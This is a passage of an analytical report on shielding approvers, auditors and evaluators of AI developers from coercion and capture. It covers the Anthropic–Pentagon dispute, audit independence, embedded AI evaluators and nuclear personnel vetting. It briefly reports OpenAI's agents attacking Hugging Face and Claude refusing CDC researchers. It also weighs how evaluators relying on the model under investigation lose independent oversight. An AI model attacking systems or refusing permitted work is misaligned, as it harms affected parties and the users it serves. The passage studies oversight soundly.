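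Guards and a private home address help protect an executive from both extortionists and violent protesters. Dividing her authority among several people makes her less useful to an extortionist but won't stop a protester, who chose her because she is famous. If a company mistakes attempted extortion for protest, it may hire her a bodyguard but still let her authorise the action alone, and the next attacker may then target her children instead.

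## State pressure on people who control technology companies

A government can keep up pressure on an executive for years because it commands the police, whereas a gang holding a family hostage has to get what it wants before the police find out. Much of the government's pressure may also be legal.

### Five forms of pressure

**Secret court orders.** Ladar Levison ran Lavabit, an encrypted email service in Texas. In June 2013 the FBI brought him a court order about one user, later identified as Edward Snowden, who had just leaked documents from the National Security Agency. Investigators then demanded the encryption keys that protected every user's traffic, and the court forbade Levison to tell anyone. He offered to collect that user's data himself, but prosecutors refused. A judge held him in contempt and fined him $5,000 a day until he handed over the keys in usable form. He handed them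 over and closed the service on 8 August. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in 2014, mainly because he had not raised his best legal arguments in time. Levison had to make these decisions largely alone, because secrecy kept him from asking users or other companies for support.

**Threats to licences and business.** In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Within days they summoned him and halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled, which was about to raise more than $30 billion. Ma made no public appearance until January 2021, and gave up control of Ant two years later. Regulators had a legitimate reason to act, since Ant arranged huge numbers of loans while banks carried most of the risk, but other founders could infer from the timing that public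 criticism might endanger their businesses.

**Exit bans.** Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, an AI company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. According to press reports in 2026, the Chinese authorities barred two of the founders from leaving China while officials reviewed the sale. A founder under an exit ban can still live at home and run his company, but the officials who can lift the ban have leverage over him.

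**Detention and prosecution.** French police arrested Pavel Durov, head of the messaging service Telegram, at an airport near Paris in August 2024. Judges placed him under formal investigation for complicity in crimes committed on the platform and for refusing to hand over information. They released him on bail of €5 million and forbade him to leave France. A month later he announced that Telegram would give the authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. He later said that Telegram had been able to do this in many countries since 2018, so it's unclear how much the arrest changed.

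**Threats to local staff.** In September 2021 Russia wanted Google and Apple to remove opposition leader Alexei Navalny's app, which told voters which candidates to back. The Washington Post later reported that Russian agents went to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and threatened her with prison if the app wasn't removed within 24 hours. Google moved her to a hotel under a false name, but the agents found her there. Both companies removed the app on the first day of voting. The threat put pressure on her superiors abroad, whom the agents couldn't arrest but who felt responsible for her.

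### What the Pentagon asked Anthropic to give up

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, is unusually well documented because their emails and memos became evidence in court. The account below of the demand and the refusal follows the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

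US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for them always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two restrictions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, writing that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance. The first objection could disappear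 as models improve, but the second would remain until the law changed. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

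Two days later, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. Amodei is one of the two people who must approve Anthropic's risk reports and deployment plans, so Hegseth was pressuring an approver as well as a supplier.

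### The measures that followed

President Trump announced the first measure on social media at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency", with civil and criminal consequences, if Anthropic did not help during the Pentagon's six-month phase-out of Claude. Hegseth's announcement followed just over an hour later.

| Measure | Effect | Result in court by late November |
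|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive, 27 February | All federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology | Unlawful, according to the California court |
| Hegseth's directive, 27 February | Military contractors must end all business with Anthropic | Unlawful, according to the California court |
| Designation under section 3252 of the defence procurement code, 3 March | Excludes Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | Set aside by the California court |
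| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), 3 March | Removes Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon | Upheld in Washington, rehearing requested |

Hegseth announced that any company supplying the military had to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence. The formal designations were much narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the letter Anthropic received on 4 March covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

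Michael wrote the four-page memo that justified the designations. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, complained that the company had become hostile in the press, and accused it of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits.

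If Michael's account is right, Anthropic was proposing that its own staff act as approvers. A commander could reasonably object to having to phone a company during a battle, and an enemy who wanted to delay an operation would have had a reason to target whoever answered. But the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Undisputed evidence also showed that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it.

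In June the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two Anthropic models and lifted them 18 days later, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The briefing doesn't link the controls to the contract dispute, though the timing looks suspicious.

### Why two courts disagreed

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's own conduct was important evidence. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before he declared it a threat. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote "we are very close here".

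Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that a company openly insisting on contract terms doesn't fit that description. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, had already refused in April to suspend the FASCSA designation. It weighed possible financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

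The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act refers to "any person", not "an adversary", and covers attempts to "manipulate" a product as well as sabotage. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation in the statute's sense. The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the law depends on what the company does, not why (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

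On that reading, the statute could cover a company for building any refusal into a model, including one that most people would welcome. The majority still required the government to show a reasonable security concern. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one government agency. In Lin's account of what seems to be the same incident, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

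By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version of Claude after delivery. The D.C. Circuit found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and would have required malicious intent under FASCSA too. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government".

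The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible because the statutes are worded differently. Their free speech rulings are harder to reconcile, since Judge Lin found unconstitutional retaliation and the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims.

### The dispute at the end of 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

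The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to accept the request because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling as well.

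Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, though the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. Anthropic's refusal could therefore keep Claude out of the two disputed uses, but it could not stop the Pentagon from using other companies' AI for them.

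Anthropic survived the pressure. It told the D.C. Circuit that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but in November it listed its shares at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The next day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The head of a smaller company might not have been able to refuse as Amodei did. But now that Anthropic is listed, many more shareholders stand to lose money when it quarrels with the government, and they may press its executives to settle.

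### Who should be able to overrule whom

One view is that when a few executives control powerful AI systems, a government can control the systems by controlling the executives, without persuading thousands of engineers or passing a law. It also gains from carrying out a threat against a company that refuses, because other companies will then take its threats more seriously. Lin concluded that the measures were meant to make a public example of Anthropic.

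Seventeen former national security officials warned the D.C. Circuit in October that no company can keep its safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also objected that Hegseth announced the result four days before he signed the formal determination.

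Anthropic's critics point out that nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and wrote that the president and the American people should decide such matters, not "unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026) makes the argument more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute. He says a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty that the armed forces shouldn't have to accept.

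Anyone worried about capture has reason to take this argument seriously. If a company's executives, whom voters cannot remove, could block military operations, then whoever captured those executives could block the operations too. Levison's and Durov's cases support a milder version of the argument. Police investigate serious crimes on private platforms, and a founder who could refuse every order would be above the law.

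Declining to sell a product for two purposes is a much weaker power than overruling a government. The Pentagon could end the contract and buy from someone else, as Hegseth himself pointed out. Lawfare argues that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". Michael's best reply is that defence contractors also build on Claude, so its limits could affect weapons that the Pentagon buys from other companies. That would justify keeping Claude out of those weapons, but not telling a contractor to stop using it for payroll.

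Accepting "all lawful uses" also means assuming that the law already prohibits what it should. Amodei objected that, on surveillance, it does not. A legislature could decide what to prohibit for every supplier at once, by public vote, whereas in a contract negotiation two officials and an executive decide by email.

### Law, courts and the person under pressure

Three tests help distinguish law enforcement from coercion: whether the government acts under a published law, whether an independent court can review its actions, and whether the pressure falls on the company or on a person.

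| Person who had to decide | Published law | Review by a court | Pressure fell on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levison | Yes, but secret orders | Yes, before he gave up the keys | Company and owner |
| Ma | Partly, as regulators were tightening the rules | None known | Company, and possibly Ma |
| Founders of Manus | Unclear | None known | The founders |
| Durov | Yes | Yes, by investigating judges | Durov |
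| Google's managers | Yes, as a court had banned Navalny's groups as extremist | Only by courts under political influence | An employee |
| Amodei | Yes for the two designations, no for the wider boycott | Yes, with final rulings months later | Company |

Russia had a law and a court ruling against Navalny's organisations, so a published law is not enough without independent judges. Even independent judges may rule too late. Lin gave final judgment exactly six months after Trump's announcement, but agencies had begun cutting off Claude the same day he made it. A company with less money might have given in before the judgment.

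Pressure on an approver personally does the most damage to their judgement. When a government threatens a company's contract, the directors can discuss the loss, publish the demand and hire lawyers, as Anthropic did. When it threatens to imprison an executive, her own interest conflicts with the company's, and she may not dare to tell her colleagues why she has changed her mind. But pressure on a person isn't always coercion, because criminal law has to apply to individuals. A court that tries Durov fairly for a crime he committed isn't coercing him, but officials would be if they offered to drop the case in return for a change to Telegram that no law required.

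If officials demand access to a model's weights, an approver at an AI developer can ask which law requires it, and whether she may show the demand to a lawyer and challenge it before she complies. An official with a valid order can answer these questions even if the order is secret. If the official instead tells her that her visa is up for renewal, she has a reason to have someone else make the decision.

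## Auditors and boards that depend on those they check

An auditor whose client will soon decide whether to rehire her can feel pressure even if no one mentions it. She may then have nothing to report, unlike an approver whose visa an official brings up to pressure her.

Suppose the hospital company hires an audit firm to check whether its AI system buys at fair prices. The head of purchasing, who recommended the system, chooses the firm, agrees a fee of $200,000 a year and decides each year whether to reappoint the firm. The auditors work from files her staff give them, share an office with those staff, and may hope to join the company. The firm depends on the people it checks for income, reappointment, information and some of its social standing.

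If an audit firm earns $200,000 a year from a client it expects to keep for ten years, a critical report that raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points would cost the firm $600,000 in expected fees. A lenient report might carry a 2 per cent chance of a scandal costing $5 million, an expected cost of $100,000. Leniency is therefore $500,000 cheaper. If the firm also sells the client advice for another $200,000 a year, the difference is $1.1 million.

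### Judgement that drifts without dishonesty

An auditor who depends on a client could decide to lie for it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) offer a different explanation, moral seduction theory, in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. They argue that conflicts of interest compromise professionals who often don't realise how far they have gone.

Accounting leaves plenty of room for this because it relies on estimates, such as how many customers will pay their debts. An auditor who would like the client's estimate to be right accepts evidence for it quickly and looks harder for faults in the evidence against it. She can defend each judgement. The next year she starts from figures she has already signed, so a stricter view would mean admitting a mistake. After several years she may accept accounts she would have rejected on her first day.

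*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which people's judgements shifted towards the interests of the party they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements were consistent with their public ones, so they apparently believed what they said.

A captured auditor thinks the accounts are fine, so unlike an approver under threat, she has nothing to report. Hiring honest people won't solve this, and harsher penalties for fraud won't deter her, because she doesn't think she is committing fraud.

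Another researcher, Nelson, defended the profession and wanted more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was the greater risk and that the industry had exploited such arguments to protect its income. Nelson had a point about the data, since volunteers in an experiment have no professional reputation to lose, while a large audit firm has one that in theory it should not risk for one client.

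### What Andersen earned from Enron

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services.

Enron's fee was less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had good reason to put its reputation first. But Enron was one of its largest clients, and David Duncan, the partner in charge of the account, owed much of his position to it. The fee could therefore matter much more to him, as the person signing the audit, than to the firm.

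In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. One of them noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and they kept it. Carl Bass, an in-house accounting expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and soon after the partners' meeting Andersen took him off Enron matters. The two companies also had close personal ties, because Enron had hired many former Andersen accountants, including Enron's chief accounting officer.

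The fees don't prove that money corrupted the audit, and studies of whether consulting fees worsen audits have had mixed results. Drift can't fully explain Andersen's conduct either, because its staff shredded Enron documents as an investigation approached. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed.

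The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It also requires a committee of directors, rather than managers, to choose the auditor. But the company still pays the auditor. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes auditors as "hired, paid, and even fired by the organizations that they audit".

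### The pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers tested what happens when the client neither chooses nor pays the auditor. Many industrial plants there have to submit a yearly pollution audit to the state regulator. Under the normal rules, each plant hired its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants, of which a random 233 came under new rules:

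- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, set high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, soon after the auditors' visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if these back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

Under the normal rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the back-checks showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors also reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

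Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which had most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports.

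The researchers changed several rules together because each deals with a different reason for a false report. An auditor gains from one when

L + m > x × P

where L is the income she would expect to lose by reporting honestly, m is the money she saves by not measuring properly, x is the chance that someone discovers the false report, and P is the penalty. Random assignment and central payment bring L close to zero, because the plant can't replace her. But with those changes alone, she could take the fixed fee, stay at home and invent the readings, since m is still positive and x is tiny. Back-checks raise x. If the researchers had introduced only back-checks, she would still have needed to please the plant to be hired again.

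The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, so a government that copied only the central fund couldn't count on the 80 per cent improvement.

Applying this to AI also requires an equivalent of the back-check. A technician can measure a chimney again, and a second evaluator can rerun a test on the same version of a model, but nobody can check a company's overall judgement about catastrophic risk by repeating a measurement.

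### Directors who joined after the chief executive

Sarbanes-Oxley relies on directors to choose auditors, but directors can depend on the chief executive as auditors do on clients. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measures this dependence by the share of directors who are "co-opted", meaning they joined after the chief executive took office. On boards with more co-opted directors, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. They were also paid more, though their pay was not tied more closely to results, and their companies invested more.

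Suppose the hospital company has nine directors, seven of whom have no business or family ties to it. By the usual measure, the board is 78 per cent independent. If five of those seven joined under the present chief executive, only two of the nine, or 22 per cent, are both independent and not co-opted. Coles and colleagues found that this measure explained the quality of monitoring better than the usual one.

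A law that makes a company replace insiders with independent directors can make co-option worse, because the sitting chief executive can influence the new appointments. *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that co-opted directors have become more common in American companies since 2002, and links them to defences that make it harder for a buyer to take over the company and remove its managers.

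A successful chief executive gives his board less reason to dismiss him. He also tends to stay longer, so the board becomes more co-opted as directors retire. This could explain part of the pattern without any misplaced loyalty. Co-option may also have benefits. *The bright side of co-opted boards* reports that such boards promote innovation by protecting managers' careers when risky projects fail. That protection is less welcome when the risk falls on people outside the company. Directors also have a reason to flatter management, since those who challenge it less are more likely to be offered seats elsewhere.

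### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A board that has not been co-opted can still lack the power to act. In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and the company's investors had no vote. On 17 November four of the board's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also a director. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no detail.

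The four OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman had the legal authority to do so. But Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did, and soon offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. One of the four directors, Ilya Sutskever, signed the employees' letter. Within five days Altman had agreed to return, and only one of the directors who dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board.

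Critics say the directors caused their own defeat. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman but acted too quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting him respond. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than safety concerns, and found that his conduct did not require his removal.

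Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave a different account that May. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and misrepresented events and the company's safety procedures, and that the directors learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. She said they acted in secret because they expected him to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. If she is right, the board depended on Altman for the information it needed to oversee him.

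The two accounts are partly compatible, since directors can have good reasons to distrust a chief executive and still handle his dismissal badly. WilmerHale's findings, like those of many reviews, also warrant some caution, because the directors who hired the firm owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back, and OpenAI published only a summary.

Better explanations might have won over some employees, but they couldn't have changed the financial interest of people about to sell their shares. The following year OpenAI gave a board committee the power to delay a model's release over safety concerns, as SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* reports. If the committee delayed an important release, it would face much the same investors and employees as the directors did in 2023.

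### Auditors under the Illinois and California laws

In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, the first American state law to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Each developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law, starting in January 2028 at the earliest, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must provide all the material the audit reasonably requires.

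These rules stop a developer from buying a favourable report outright. But the auditor still wants next year's contract, and that incentive was enough to corrupt the audits in Gujarat. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted reports, which would make back-checks difficult too.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity (CIO Dive). A state agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the registry, according to CalMatters. This puts auditors who are too lenient at risk, at least if someone complains, but it doesn't protect a strict auditor whose client would rather hire a different auditor from the registry.

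### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September, promising to bring in an external auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is independent or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined. The auditor is also supposed to report to an independent board committee, whose independence depends on how its members were chosen.

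In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Faculty directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The arrangement resembles Andersen's position at Enron, though there is no evidence that Faculty has softened a finding.

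In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, company laptops and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can dispute the redactions in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

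METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Funders committed about $71 million to it in six months (METR's *Updates*). It therefore depends on developers for information much more than for income. It has also been willing to criticise them. In May METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's case on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic gave METR wider access five months later.

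OpenAI has kept more control. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, the company's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account, which METR (2026) disclosed at the top. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

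Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. In October OpenAI dismissed three researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, the dismissals give other employees a reason to say less to Apollo.

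The table shows the position in December 2026. Where the terms don't settle who can end the work, it gives the likely answer.

| Arrangement | Selects the checker | Pays | Can end the work | Controls access | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Developer, by hiring another firm next year | Developer, but the law requires it to share what the audit needs | Law passed, audits from 2028 |
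| California AB 1405 | Client, from a state registry | Client | Client; the state can also remove an auditor from the registry | Client, unless another law applies | Signed |
| White House accord | Company | Not specified, probably the company | Company | Company | Voluntary promise |
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | METR's funders | Either side | Anthropic, with broad access agreed | Under way |
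| Anthropic and Faculty | Anthropic | Anthropic | Either side | Anthropic | Early stage |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | METR is unpaid, other terms unclear | Either side | OpenAI, project by project | First projects agreed |

In every row, the company under examination, or the client, chooses who examines it. The companies have a serious reason to want some control, because evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its negotiations, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports.

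Evaluators also increasingly depend on AI to read the evidence. METR and its partner had six days on site to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Mother Jones reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". If the model under investigation, or a closely related one, summarises the records, the evaluators are in the same position as approvers who read only the AI system's briefing.

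Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*). But a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. AI companies could come closer to that model by paying into a common fund. A public body would use the fund to hire evaluators, whom it could find through California's registry, and assign them by lot, as in Gujarat. Only a handful of groups can do the work, so the lottery would keep sending the same evaluators to the same few companies. The public body would therefore also need to pay for training new ones.

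## Vetting people entrusted with dangerous authority

Assigning evaluators at random stops a company from picking a friendly one, but a random draw can still pick someone who is deep in debt, drinks heavily or works for a foreign government. The US nuclear forces have screened people for such problems since the early 1960s and keep checking them for as long as they hold the job.

### How the two nuclear programmes work

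The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) covers military staff, civilians and contractors who handle American nuclear weapons or the systems that control them. Under the Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a certifying official, usually the unit's commander, decides who is fit to serve.

Before certifying anyone, the commander reviews the candidate's background investigation results and personnel file and interviews the candidate in person. Medical staff review the candidate's health records and arrange a mental health consultation if the records warrant one. Drug testing is compulsory. People in certain command-and-control posts can also face random polygraph tests, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025).

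After that, the commander has to observe certified staff often and consistently. Staff agree to let officials see records such as police files and credit reports, and must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. A commander who has doubts about someone can suspend them for three months, and extend the suspension to a year, without starting permanent removal. Permanent removal, or decertification, needs a second official's approval and stays on the person's record, though the head of the service can later reinstate them.

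The Department of Energy, which builds the weapons, has its own Human Reliability Program (HRP) under a federal regulation known as 10 CFR Part 712. Its members need a high-level security clearance, but the clearance isn't enough. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2017), a proposed revision of the rule, explains that officials who decide on clearances may not consider what a person's job requires. The HRP adds a yearly review by the supervisor and a yearly medical assessment, along with psychological testing and an interview, according to the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?*

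Under the Department of Energy's *Supervisory review* rule, a Human Reliability Program supervisor who immediately removes someone must stop them working, block their access to the material and tell management within 24 hours. The removal is a precaution, not a finding against the person, and they can contest it.

Removal can be slower in practice. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegations of Mismanagement of the Human Reliability Program* (2017) found that two employees at Oak Ridge National Laboratory kept doing HRP work for up to six days after an official had decided to remove them, because the signed letter had not reached the contractor who restricted access. It also found that nobody involved kept a complete list of removals. A suspended approver of AI actions could approve many of them in six days, so the decision to suspend her should automatically revoke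 her power to approve.

### Who gets removed

Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, compiled the Defense Department's yearly figures for the PRP.

| Year | People certified | Permanently removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1980 | 114,028 | 5,327 | 4.7% |
| 1985 | 101,598 | 3,293 | 3.2% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

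By the end of 2016 only 10,603 people were certified under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). This was partly because the Air Force had moved its guards to a separate programme, which covered another 36,464 people, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017).

Drug abuse accounted for 30 per cent of the roughly 66,000 removals between 1975 and 1990. Mental, physical or character traits accounted for 20 per cent, courts martial and similar legal trouble for 16, poor attitude for 15, alcohol for 11 and negligence for 8. No category is specifically for spying or bribery, though some spies and bribe-takers may be among the convictions. The PRP evidently focuses mostly on people who might be careless or unstable, rather than on people who might be captured.

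Many of the people removed were probably not dangerous. In 2016 the Air Force reviewed 3,167 guards it had removed or turned down, and found 2,628 of them eligible. Some grounds for exclusion no longer applied, such as a healed injury or poor work after hypnosis. The Air Force had also been struggling to fill these posts, so it had a reason to be lenient.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Vetting for disloyalty is harder than vetting for drug use because disloyal people are rare and no test for them is reliable. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, illustrated the consequences in its 2003 report *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* with a hypothetical agency that tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. The agency can choose how suspicious a result has to be to count as a failure.

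| | Set to catch most spies | Set to spare innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 5% |

With the first setting, the test catches 80 per cent of spies and wrongly fails 16 per cent of everyone else. Only one employee in 1,000 is a spy, so by Bayes' rule

P(spy | fails) = (0.001 × 0.8) / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.16) ≈ 0.005

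The agency would have to investigate about 200 people for each spy it found, and two spies would pass the test. With the second setting, it would investigate few innocent people but miss eight spies out of ten. The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening their staff. Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

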